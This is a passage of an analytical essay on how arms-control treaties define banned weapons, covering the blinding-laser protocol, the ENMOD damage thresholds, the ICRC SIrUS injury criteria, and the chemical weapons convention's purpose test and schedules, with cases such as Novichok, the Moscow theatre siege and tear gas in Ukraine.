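The Vienna conference kept the prohibition on weapons designed to blind but dropped the prohibition on blinding people. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone with a laser rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Britain said that it would have to restrict its rangefinders, which would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding, and suggested a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people. China thought this too weak because it would not cover a soldier who blinded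 people on his own initiative. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations privately agreed to replace the prohibition on blinding with the duty of precaution that became Article 2. The United States preferred to define a prohibited laser by its design, although in 1899 it had wanted to define a prohibited bullet by the wound it caused.

States immediately disagreed about what the final text prohibited. On adoption, Mexico, Ecuador and Iran said that the protocol banned deliberate blinding, and the American delegation objected to such statements. In November an Army lawyer wrote that the parties had outlawed blinding soldiers en masse but not blinding an individual enemy soldier. Perry rejected this reading the following May. The ICRC's shorter proposed sentence would have left less room for this disagreement.

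But the Pentagon went further than the text required. On 5 October, while delegates were settling the final wording, it cancelled the LCMS, even though it had always described it as an anti-optics device. Doswald-Beck also reported signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser. She concluded that governments were following the general aim of the protocol rather than its exact words.

### Dazzlers and lasers aimed at aircrews

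A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm a person's sight temporarily, without lasting injury. Article 1 does not cover dazzlers because it refers to "permanent" blindness. Britain put a dazzler called the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s and later discontinued it. American forces took experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, but their commander, Anthony Zinni, forbade troops to use them for dazzling. Marines instead frightened people away by shining a spot of light on their chests with a laser called Saber 203.

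Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The injury therefore depends on where the victim is standing, while the ban in Article 1 depends on what the designers intended. A smoke shell that burns people falls outside Protocol III for much the same reason. Protocol IV does at least require feasible precautions under Article 2, and these would seem to include a minimum firing distance or a device that cuts the power when someone comes too close.

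Recent incidents have mostly involved aircraft. In July 2025 Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador after a Chinese warship, by Berlin's account, pointed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea. The aircraft was working for a European Union mission that protects shipping, and its crew broke off the flight and returned to Djibouti. The German defence ministry said that there had been no reason for the act and no prior contact (Euronews, 2025). In November 2025 the British defence secretary, John Healey, said that the Russian ship Yantar had directed lasers at pilots monitoring it north of Scotland (Defense News, *UK defense secretary warns Russia over spy ship course*, 2025).

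Article 1 probably covers neither incident. Naharnet's *Berlin says China targeted German plane with laser over Red Sea* reports that it was not immediately clear whether the Chinese laser was a weapon or part of a guidance system. A guidance system is not a "laser weapon", whatever the crew meant to do with it, and a dazzler is not designed to blind people permanently.

The protocol also has no article on scope, so it takes its scope from the convention, which governs armed conflict. Germany and China were not at war, nor were Britain and Russia. In 1995 Austria proposed applying the protocol in peacetime too, and several states wanted it to apply "in all circumstances". The United States later promised not to use the banned weapons at any time.

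An older agreement would fit these incidents better. In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prevent dangerous military activities in peacetime, including any use of lasers that might harm the other side's personnel or damage its equipment. This rule applies regardless of who designed the laser or why. The agreement bound only the two countries and did not take effect until January 1990. Peters reports four incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft in the autumn before that, one of which injured a crew member's sight.

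### High-energy lasers

In 1995 the typical high-energy laser was a proposed defence against ballistic missiles. Armies now want lasers to shoot down drones, which are cheap and arrive in large numbers. *China showcases portable laser weapons for a single soldier* (Wei, 2026) describes a series of high-energy lasers, shown in Beijing, that one soldier can carry. In August 2026, *Pequim exibe laser LY‑1 em navio anfíbio* (Sputnik Brasil, 2026), from a Russian state outlet, reported that China had displayed an anti-drone laser on a navy ship at Scarborough Shoal, in the South China Sea. China's J-36 fighter may be getting a laser to defend it against missiles, though Cazalet (2026), in *AVIC graphic surfaces depicting a high-energy laser on J-36*, sees many open questions.

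A laser that can disable a drone can also blind a person, and even its diffuse reflection may be unsafe to look at. Article 1 still permits such lasers, provided that blinding people is not one of their combat functions. A ban on lasers above a certain power would by now have outlawed the main use armies have for them, and governments would probably have ignored it. The purpose test has avoided that problem, but it also lets armies acquire large numbers of portable lasers that are physically able to do what the LCMS did, and only training and orders will prevent soldiers from using them that way.

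The protocol does not cover burns to the skin. Protocol III would not cover them either, because its definition requires a chemical reaction and a laser delivers only light. The general rule against unnecessary suffering would apply to an army that used an anti-drone laser to burn soldiers.

### What parties may still do

Ten states wanted the protocol to ban production. Four others objected that a ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. The protocol contains no such ban, so a party may research, develop, build and store a blinding laser. Perry acknowledged in 1996 that research, development and production remained lawful, but said the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

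The design test would make a production ban hard to enforce. An inspector who opened a portable laser would find a beam source and a sight, and would have to look for the weapon's purpose in design papers and training manuals. The ban on transfer does not solve this problem, but it applies before a weapon is used, which matters because most armies buy their advanced weapons. According to Peters, no earlier treaty had banned both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

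### Was it a ban in advance?

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, and United Nations records list 109 parties. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said this was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before it was deployed on the battlefield. Because of this claim, people who want to ban other technologies early, including some forms of AI, often cite the protocol as a precedent.

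The claim is a little too strong. The United States sent prototypes of two laser weapons, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the Kuwaiti desert who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and was instantly blinded. The ICRC described him as one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. He was looking through a rangefinder, so his vision was not "unenhanced", and a weapon designed only to blind people using such optics would fall outside Article 1.

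States banned the weapon before anyone mass-produced it. By then they knew its range, the injury it caused and the price of the American version, $85,000 to $100,000. Doctors and laser specialists had examined the effects at meetings over nearly two years. The negotiators were describing prototypes and a product in a sales leaflet, which is much easier than describing a weapon nobody has built.

Nobody seems to have documented a clear breach since, but one would be hard to recognise because a dazzler fired at close range can cause the same injury as a banned weapon.

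Low demand explains part of this record, as it does for Protocol I. The United States had spent more than $400 million without fully fielding any system. The weapons needed a direct line of sight, and their operators could not easily tell whether they had hit anything. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Some demand remained, though, since the Army had just ordered the LCMS. The United States also had reasons to want a ban. A Marine Corps document warned that enemy lasers could make it too dangerous for marines to use binoculars or rangefinders.

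The main purpose of the same Vienna conference was to tighten the rules on landmines, which armies everywhere had and used. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the conference completed only the laser protocol, and the landmine talks had to continue the following year.

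## Setting a measurable level of harm: environmental warfare and the Red Cross injury criteria

The eyesight threshold in the laser protocol measures an injury to one person. The 1976 convention on environmental warfare, known as ENMOD, sets a threshold for damage to a whole region. In 1997 the Red Cross proposed injury thresholds for judging any weapon used against people. States accepted ENMOD's threshold, though nobody has yet lodged a complaint under the convention. They rejected the Red Cross proposal within four years.

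### Several hundred square kilometres

During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds over Laos to make rain. The cloud seeding achieved very little, but it alarmed the US Senate, which called for a treaty against weather warfare. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties in August 1975. The UN General Assembly approved a negotiated text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

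ENMOD forbids its parties to harm one another with environmental modification techniques whose effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The treaty covers techniques that change the earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The ban therefore applies only when both the method and the amount of harm meet the treaty's criteria.

The negotiators explained the threshold of harm in separate understandings, which the United Nations printed in its treaty series. "Widespread" means an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. "Severe" has no numerical threshold and covers serious or significant harm to people, natural and economic resources, or other assets. UNODA counts the understandings as an integral part of the convention, but the ICRC's factsheet *1976 Convention on the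 Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) treats them as separate from it.

Since any one of the three conditions is enough, much of the treaty's coverage depends on the vaguest word, "severe". A flood that covers fifty square kilometres and drains in a week fails both numerical tests, but it would surely be severe if it drowned a town. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses almost the same three words for environmental damage, but joins them with "and". Its negotiators took "long-term" to mean a decade or more, about forty times the minimum duration for "long-lasting" damage under the environmental warfare treaty.

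The US Defense Department had asked for a minimum scale in 1974, apparently to keep the option of making fog or rain on a battlefield. The Polish diplomat Jozef Goldblat, who wanted an absolute ban, later complained that the threshold exempted smaller-scale techniques. It probably exempts few. A Dutch delegate who searched for hostile uses the text would still permit found little beyond creating or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border.

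Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026) report in *ENMOD* that the treaty has 78 parties and has never led to a formal complaint or a court case. The parties held review conferences in 1984 and 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes. As with undetectable fragments, low demand for the weapons is the most likely reason for the lack of complaints and court cases. American officials had already concluded that manipulating the weather had limited military use and that they would lose little by giving up the research.

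The few real cases have raised doubts about whether ENMOD covers the method used, but hardly any about whether the harm was great enough. In 1991 Iraq set fire to huge numbers of oil wells. Argentina called this a clear example of what ENMOD prohibits, but Iraq was not a party to the treaty. The 1992 conference agreed that the treaty covers herbicides if they upset the ecological balance of a region and so cause harm above the threshold. The parties could not agree on whether it also covers other simple methods.

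The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in 2023, during a war between two parties to ENMOD, affected about 7,300 square kilometres, which is clearly enough to count as "widespread". But a complainant would have to show that Russia breached the dam deliberately and that releasing a reservoir manipulates a natural process, and would then have to take the complaint to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken, legal advisers at the ICRC, argue that better monitoring has made the thresholds easier to police. That is true of area and duration, but measuring them was not the difficulty in this case.

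### Ordinary weapons as the baseline

The rule against unnecessary suffering had no unit of measurement. Robin Coupland, a Red Cross surgeon, set out to supply one through the SIrUS Project, named after "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The project grew out of a symposium at Montreux in March 1996, and the ICRC published its proposals in September 1997.

Coupland, in *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (1998), complained that the bans on dum-dum bullets and blinding lasers prohibited a technology rather than its effect. A manufacturer could give a lawful bullet a higher velocity so that it caused the same large wounds, much as Captain Crozier had predicted. Coupland wanted reviewers to consider the injury before the technology.

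The project drew on an ICRC database of 26,636 war-wounded people admitted to hospital and on military medical literature. The figures for deaths in the field had to come from the literature, since people who die there never reach a hospital. Together the two sources covered about fifty years of conflicts.

Coupland's group took as its baseline the weapons that armies already used, provided that they injured by projectiles or ordinary explosions and did not by design strike a particular part of the body. These weapons killed no more than 22% of their victims in the field and no more than 5% of those who reached hospital. Fewer than 10% of the survivors had grade 3 wounds, the largest category on the Red Cross scale. The group then proposed that a weapon causes superfluous injury if its design foreseeably produces any of the following:

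- a specific disease, a specific abnormal state of body or mind, a specific and permanent disability, or a specific disfigurement
- death in the field for more than 25% of victims, or death in hospital for more than 5%
- grade 3 wounds
- effects for which doctors have no well-recognised and proven treatment

The word "design" excludes effects that depend on the user. A sniper who aims at heads will kill most of the people he hits, but a reviewer can't judge the rifle's design by that death rate. The hospital figures below cover 8,762 patients who arrived within 24 hours of injury.

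| Cause of injury | Patients | Deaths | Hospital mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 2,926 | 118 | 4.0% |
| Bullets | 2,706 | 124 | 4.6% |
| Mines, all injuries | 3,028 | 121 | 4.0% |
| Mines, amputations only | 890 | 55 | 6.2% |
| Burns | 102 | 19 | 18.6% |

A buried anti-personnel mine takes off the foot or leg of whoever steps on it. This is a permanent disability, and it is specific because the mine always explodes under the foot. That criterion alone would be enough to condemn the weapon. The wounds are also grade 3, and the hospital mortality of 6.2% is above the limit. Coupland did not count the injury as untreatable because surgeons know how to treat it, although it takes on average twice as many operations and four times as many blood transfusions as other wounds.

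The mortality result is weaker than it looks because it covers only the 890 amputees. Mine casualties as a whole died no more often than people hit by fragments. Patients who lost a limb have severe injuries, and a similarly selected group of bullet wounds would presumably exceed 5% mortality too. The selection is defensible because the full group probably includes bystanders whom the mine hit from a distance. But whether the mine exceeds the 5% threshold then depends on how the analyst groups the casualties.

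### Military necessity

The legal objection that caused the most unease was that the criteria ignored the military reasons for using a weapon. McClelland, a British Army lawyer who reviewed new equipment, wrote in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36 of Additional Protocol* (2003) that they provided "only half the equation", arguing that nobody can call an injury superfluous without first deciding what is militarily necessary. The International Court of Justice had taken the same view in 1996, when it described unnecessary suffering as harm beyond what is unavoidable in achieving a legitimate military objective.

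The criteria left out a weapon's military usefulness. Germany's pointed rifle bullet, which tended to tumble in the body, is a good example. The 1905 version had a range of 3,800 yards, compared with 2,700 for the round-nosed bullet it replaced. Parks (2010), in *International Legal Initiatives to Restrict Military Small Arms Ammunition*, says that governments judged the extra range and accuracy to be worth the slightly worse wounds, a judgment that may have been wrong but that hospital statistics could not have disproved.

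Coupland had already answered that the criteria only separate the effects of ordinary weapons from other effects, and that legal and moral judgement comes afterwards. But he had also offered them as a way of determining which weapons cause superfluous injury, and military lawyers reasonably read them that way. He also made an exception for necessity. Crews of tanks and ships often die when an anti-tank or anti-ship weapon hits them, but he accepted that armies need such destructive weapons and that the mortality limit could not be used to decide whether they were legal.

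McClelland's objection would defeat any attempt to turn the general rule into numerical medical criteria. Effect-based bans are still possible, because states can weigh military necessity while they negotiate and then leave it out of the treaty text. ENMOD, for example, has no exception for necessity.

### Lawful weapons and narrow margins

W. Hays Parks, the Pentagon lawyer who represented the United States in many of these negotiations, found it odd to worry about a small rifle bullet when armies may lawfully blow an enemy apart with an artillery shell or burn him with napalm. Coupland could answer this objection for shells, because he judged a weapon by all its victims together, and most people wounded by fragments survive. The figures for burns ruled out the same answer for napalm, but Coupland thought that the mortality limit did apply to burning weapons, and would probably have counted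 this in favour of his criteria.

Anti-tank weapons are harder to deal with because Coupland's exception for them depends on a weapon's "primary use". This adds a purpose test to a definition based on effect and revives the old argument about exploding bullets. In 1998 the ICRC questioned a Norwegian 12.7 mm round, arguing that it was an exploding anti-personnel bullet. According to Parks (2001), in *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms*, its developer intended it mainly for use against equipment. The four countries that made it disputed the ICRC's tests, and a retest refuted the claim. Any definition that exempts weapons for use against equipment will lead to similar disputes, whatever percentages it sets.

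Other problems came from the numbers. Among hospital patients wounded by ordinary bullets, 4.6% died, and with a sample of that size the true figure could easily be a little over 5%. The true figure for mine amputations could be a little under 5%. The criterion on grade 3 wounds gave no percentage. If the intended limit was 10%, bullets could be above or below it, since 9.9% of bullet wounds were grade 3, with a margin of error from 9.1% to 10.7%. Medical experts also criticised the wound scale itself.

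Better data and a clearer limit would have solved some of these problems, but raising the hospital mortality limit to 7% so that rifles fell within it would also have put mines within it. Mortality distinguishes burns from bullet wounds quite well, but it is similar for mine injuries and bullet wounds. The case against mines therefore had to rest mainly on the type of injury, for which the criteria set no numerical limit.

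### Injuries that vary with circumstances

Parks made the argument about variation most fully against a related Swiss proposal, which would have judged ammunition by how far a bullet travels through soft tissue before it turns sideways. The American 5.56 mm bullets turn after eleven or twelve centimetres on average, but about 15% turn sooner and 15% later. Parks accused the Swiss of presenting the bullets that turn early as the norm. He added that a bullet's effect also depends on the range and the path it takes through the body.

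Coupland's averages include near and far shots and hits on every part of the body, so they largely answer this objection for weapons with thousands of recorded victims. But they also reflect the medical care the victims received. Faster ambulances can raise hospital mortality by bringing in people who would otherwise have died on the way, so the same rifle could then exceed the 5% limit.

The project most wanted reviewers to judge new weapons, but a new weapon has not yet produced any patients whose injuries can be measured. Coupland suggested testing for large wounds in a laboratory. Like the Mexican and Swedish bullet test of 1979, this would measure a technical proxy for the injury. AI laws with thresholds in deaths or money need a similar prediction if someone has to apply them before the harm occurs. ENMOD needs no such prediction because a party breaks the treaty only when the damage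 actually happens.

### How the project ended

Doctors liked the project more than governments did. In 1998 the World Medical Association urged its members to endorse the criteria, and thirteen national associations had done so by April 1999. The American government objected even to the ICRC's involvement. Parks thought that the ICRC had no mandate to judge weapons and was trying to take the decision away from states, objections that would have applied to any criteria.

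The ICRC soon conceded that military necessity should be considered. In late 1999 it asked states to check whether a weapon's design would cause any of the listed effects, to weigh those effects against the weapon's military usefulness, and to consider whether another lawful weapon could do the same job. The new list included virtually inevitable death in the field and high hospital mortality, but the ICRC had dropped the limits of 25% and 5%.

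The project failed despite these changes. *ICRC Expert Meeting on Legal Reviews of Weapons and the SIrUS Project* (Daoust 2001) lists twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, as participants in a meeting in Switzerland in January 2001. Parks says that experts there and at an earlier meeting "roundly condemned" the project and that the ICRC then let it lapse. Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey say more mildly, in *New wars, new weapons?* (2002), that the meeting did not broadly accept the specific proposals. McClelland recalls a general welcome for the attention the project had drawn to weapons reviews.

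Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they adopt it, but few had a procedure for doing so. The experts did agree that this duty was important, and the ICRC followed up the meeting with a guide to such reviews in 2006. Daoust and colleagues still wanted reviewers to estimate the deaths, injuries and disabilities a weapon would cause, but they set no numerical limit and treated the estimate as one consideration alongside the weapon's military advantage.

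## Chemical and biological weapons: a ban by purpose with technical lists

The Red Cross criteria judged a weapon by the injuries it caused. The biological and chemical weapons conventions instead use the general purpose criterion, under which whether a tank of chemicals or a flask of bacteria counts as a weapon depends on its holder's purpose. The chemical convention also has schedules, which list specific chemicals, and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The biological convention has neither, so comparing the two is close to an experiment on how much a treaty's wording can achieve without inspectors.

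### Two versions of one criterion

Article I of the biological convention, quoted on the United Nations page *Biological Weapons* (UNRCPD), commits parties "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, store or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A second clause bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

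The article names no specific germs and covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", including a virus that a laboratory builds from scratch. In *The INTENT Framework*, a 2025 proposal published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Bijl, Cürük and Ding consider the definition future-proof for this reason. They apply it to gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population) and to pathogens designed with the help of AI.

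Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical), as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A chemical is toxic if it can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". The definition doesn't cover harm to plants, so a weedkiller counts as toxic only if it can also harm people or animals in these ways.

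Four kinds of purpose are permitted:

- peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on poisoning anyone, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

The chemical convention therefore uses all three kinds of definition. It defines toxic chemicals by their effect, classes holdings of them as weapons according to their purpose, and uses technical lists to determine what inspectors routinely check.

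The chemical and biological conventions use slightly different criteria. The chemical convention requires a judgment about what the holder intends, with the types and quantities serving as a check on the holder's own account. The biological convention's clause on agents does not mention intention, so a government that cannot justify a tonne of anthrax is in breach whatever it meant to do with it. Bijl and colleagues, like most people, call the biological convention's whole definition intent-based, but that is strictly true only of the clause on weapons and equipment.

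Both treaties start with a ban and treat permitted purposes as exceptions. Under the laser protocol, by contrast, a laser is lawful unless somebody shows that its designers meant it to blind. The treaties' approach looks like a presumption against the holder, though neither treaty specifies who has to prove what.

If diplomats had drawn up a list of banned chemicals in 1925, it would have become outdated. It would have included chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas, but not the nerve agents, which German chemists discovered in the 1930s while looking for insecticides.

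### Chlorine, step by step

Chlorine is a good example because nearly every country needs it and the chemical convention does not list it. Suppose an official finds cylinders of it at a town's waterworks. Chlorine is a toxic chemical because it damages the lungs, so the ban covers the cylinders unless they are held for a permitted purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose. Disinfecting drinking water is a permitted purpose, and chlorine is a suitable chemical for it. A manager who kept the nerve agent sarin and gave the same reason would fail the test of type. For a plant that uses a tonne of chlorine a month, three tonnes is a sensible reserve, but three hundred is more than water treatment would justify. The convention does not set a figure, so the answer depends on things like consumption and delivery times.

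If an army takes ten of the cylinders to an airfield to drop them on a village, they become chemical weapons, although neither the gas nor the steel has changed. Article II covers chemicals and munitions "together or separately", so the gas counts even if the army never puts it in a special bomb. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the convention prohibits far more than the poison-filled shell people commonly imagine.

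The Syrian government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks of mustard gas and sarin ingredients. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on Saraqib in February 2018 and on Douma that April, killing 43 people in Douma. Syria denied it. The convention's definition of a chemical weapon clearly covered these attacks, but it could not have stopped them, because Syria needed chlorine to treat its water and inspectors were not going to remove it all.

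A definition this broad also covers acts that nobody had in mind. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, put irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American statute that implements the convention. Read literally, the statute covered her conduct, because Congress had copied the treaty's definition almost word for word. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014. Most of the justices thought Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant the statute to cover a local assault. Such mistakes have been rare, presumably because the permitted purposes exempt nearly everything people do with toxic chemicals.

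### What the schedules are for

The OPCW cannot inspect everyone who owns a common chemical such as bleach. Article II says that the schedules contain chemicals "identified for the application of verification measures", so their purpose is to guide declarations and inspections. A chemical can be a weapon whether or not it is listed.

| Schedule | Chemicals | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
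| 1 | Past weapons and close relatives, with little or no other use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | No more than one tonne per country, for a few purposes only; strict declaration and inspection |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | BZ (causes delirium), some precursors | Declaration above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
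| 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry makes in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | Declaration of production above 30 tonnes a year |

The order of the schedules follows commercial use more than deadliness. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, yet it is in Schedule 3, which has the lightest controls, because plastics manufacturers need huge amounts of it. The order is still quite a sensible way to allocate inspectors' time.

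The schedules have some legal force of their own, but they only add restrictions. For example, a company could not make a Schedule 1 chemical for industrial use, because the convention permits these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

The lists have also made compliance measurable. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that parties had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors could not produce a comparable figure for a treaty that depends on terms such as "primary effect" or "specifically designed".

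### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a scientist in the programme, revealed it in 1992, as negotiators were finishing the chemical convention. The formulas were still secret, and the agents did not go into the schedules.

In March 2018 someone put a Novichok nerve agent on the front door handle of the Salisbury home of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy who had worked for Britain. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, died that July after spraying herself from a perfume bottle that contained the same agent. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* recounts that the OPCW confirmed the attackers had used a Novichok.

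If the schedules had defined the ban, the agent's makers would have broken no rule on chemical weapons. But Article II prohibited the agent, because a nerve agent is toxic and assassination is not a permitted purpose. Russia denied the attack and denied having such a programme, but it did not argue that an unlisted agent was lawful.

The affair reflected much worse on verification. In September 2017 the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes. Parties must declare every chemical weapon they own, listed or not, so a hidden stock of Novichok would have been a breach from the day Russia joined. But inspectors check what a state declares, and they had no schedule entry for these compounds that would have prompted them to ask.

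The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), they used paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article XV, a shortcut for technical changes to the annexes. An ordinary amendment to the convention needs a special conference at which no party votes against it, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. The shortcut works as follows:

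1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. If anyone objects, the annual conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
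5. The change binds every party 180 days after the director-general announces it, without ratification and without a right to opt out.

The Council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia at first objected and made its own proposal, then changed its position once other states had accepted that proposal. The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019. Together they added five families of compounds, which Chemistry World describes as the first additions since the convention took effect in 1997. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the date of entry into force. The whole process took less than twenty months, and Russia took part even though Britain blamed it for the attack. The parties to the conventional weapons convention, by comparison, have failed for years to agree even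 to discuss white phosphorus.

Listing put the new agents under declaration and verification rules, which Costanzi Research calls particularly stringent for Schedule 1 chemicals. A defence laboratory that keeps a little Novichok for testing gas masks now has to count it towards its country's one-tonne limit, and may pass samples only to laboratories in other states that have joined the convention. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set out the new duties before they took effect. Listing also helps customs officers and prosecutors, who generally work from lists. The drawback is that a public entry has to describe the chemicals, so anyone with bad intentions can learn which ones governments fear.

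The schedules fell behind again almost at once. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list, even though each new entry covered a whole family of related molecules. The omission made no legal difference because the general purpose criterion applied to the agent anyway.

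### Tear gas

The convention's wording is weakest where states may use toxic chemicals on people. Police forces wanted to keep tear gas, and many armies were willing to give it up in battle, so the negotiators created a separate category. Article II defines a riot control agent by its effect, as an unscheduled chemical that quickly irritates or disables people but whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. Article I, as reproduced by the University of Oslo, binds parties "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".

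Police may use tear gas on their own citizens, but soldiers may not use it as a weapon in war. One reason is that a soldier who sees a cloud drifting towards him cannot tell tear gas from nerve gas, and his commanders may retaliate with chemical weapons. Another is that armies rarely use tear gas on its own. American troops in Vietnam used it to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers, and other weapons could then reach them. Tear gas can save lives in a riot and help kill people in a war, so its effect on the body is a poor guide to the harm it does.

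The convention does not define "method of warfare", and the United States has used this ambiguity. When it joined, it kept a 1975 executive order that allows its forces to use riot control agents in certain defensive situations, such as controlling rioting prisoners of war or rescuing downed aircrew. The convention also requires each party to declare which riot control agents it holds but not how much of each, so outsiders cannot easily apply the quantity test.

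The effect-based definition of a riot control agent at least excludes stronger chemicals. In 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The Kremlin called the accusation baseless. Chloropicrin stings the eyes much as tear gas does, but no government could defend it as a riot control agent because it is listed in Schedule 3.

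### The Moscow theatre and the 2021 decision

In October 2002 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. On the fourth day, Russian security forces pumped an aerosol through the ventilation system, waited for it to take effect, and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol and the poor medical care that followed. Russia's health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. British government chemists later found traces of two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing and in a urine sample.

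The drugs were plainly toxic, and their effects did not wear off quickly enough for them to qualify as riot control agents. But the convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", and the word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riots. On that reading, police may use other toxic chemicals if the type and quantity suit the task. On the stricter reading, only riot control agents are suitable for use on a crowd, because nobody can control the dose each person breathes. Supporters of the stricter reading have to treat lethal injection, which some states use to execute prisoners, as a special case.

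The deaths in the theatre are strong evidence that the type of chemical did not suit the purpose. The rescuers were trying to save the people they drugged, but killed about one in seven. But when survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights, the court ruled in 2011 that using the gas had not in itself violated the right to life, though the badly planned rescue and medical care had. The court was applying human rights law and did not settle what the chemical convention allowed.

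The parties to the convention took nineteen years to answer the question. On 1 December 2021 their annual conference decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Russia and China voted against. The decision does not affect ordinary tear gas, because it irritates nerve endings in the eyes, nose and skin rather than acting on the brain.

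This decision left Article II unchanged. It removed one activity from a permitted purpose, so under the general purpose criterion a government can no longer lawfully stock such an aerosol for its police. This is a simpler way to repair a definition than amending it, but its legal weight is less certain, because a state that voted no can argue that a majority cannot reinterpret a treaty on its behalf. The decision does not cover darts or injections.

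### Tear gas in Ukraine

The OPCW has confirmed three times that CS, the most common tear gas, was present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Its first report, OPCW (2024), found CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it, in samples that two laboratories analysed independently. The second, OPCW (2025), found CS or its breakdown products in every grenade collected from dugouts at two positions, and in soil and plants nearby. In June 2025 the agency reported CS in seven more samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. None of these findings established who had used the gas.

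Ukraine then ran its own investigation with OPCW help and sent the result to the convention's 193 parties in November 2026. Meduza, summarising the Associated Press, calls it the first investigation to link the use of CS in the war to the Russian military. The investigation focuses on one incident in September 2024, when a drone dropped a grenade into a Ukrainian trench, and relies partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Ukraine also counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical attention. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that the OPCW said Ukraine's methods met its technical standards. This does not amount to the OPCW itself blaming Russia, and the OPCW's laboratory findings cover only a handful of the 14,000 incidents.

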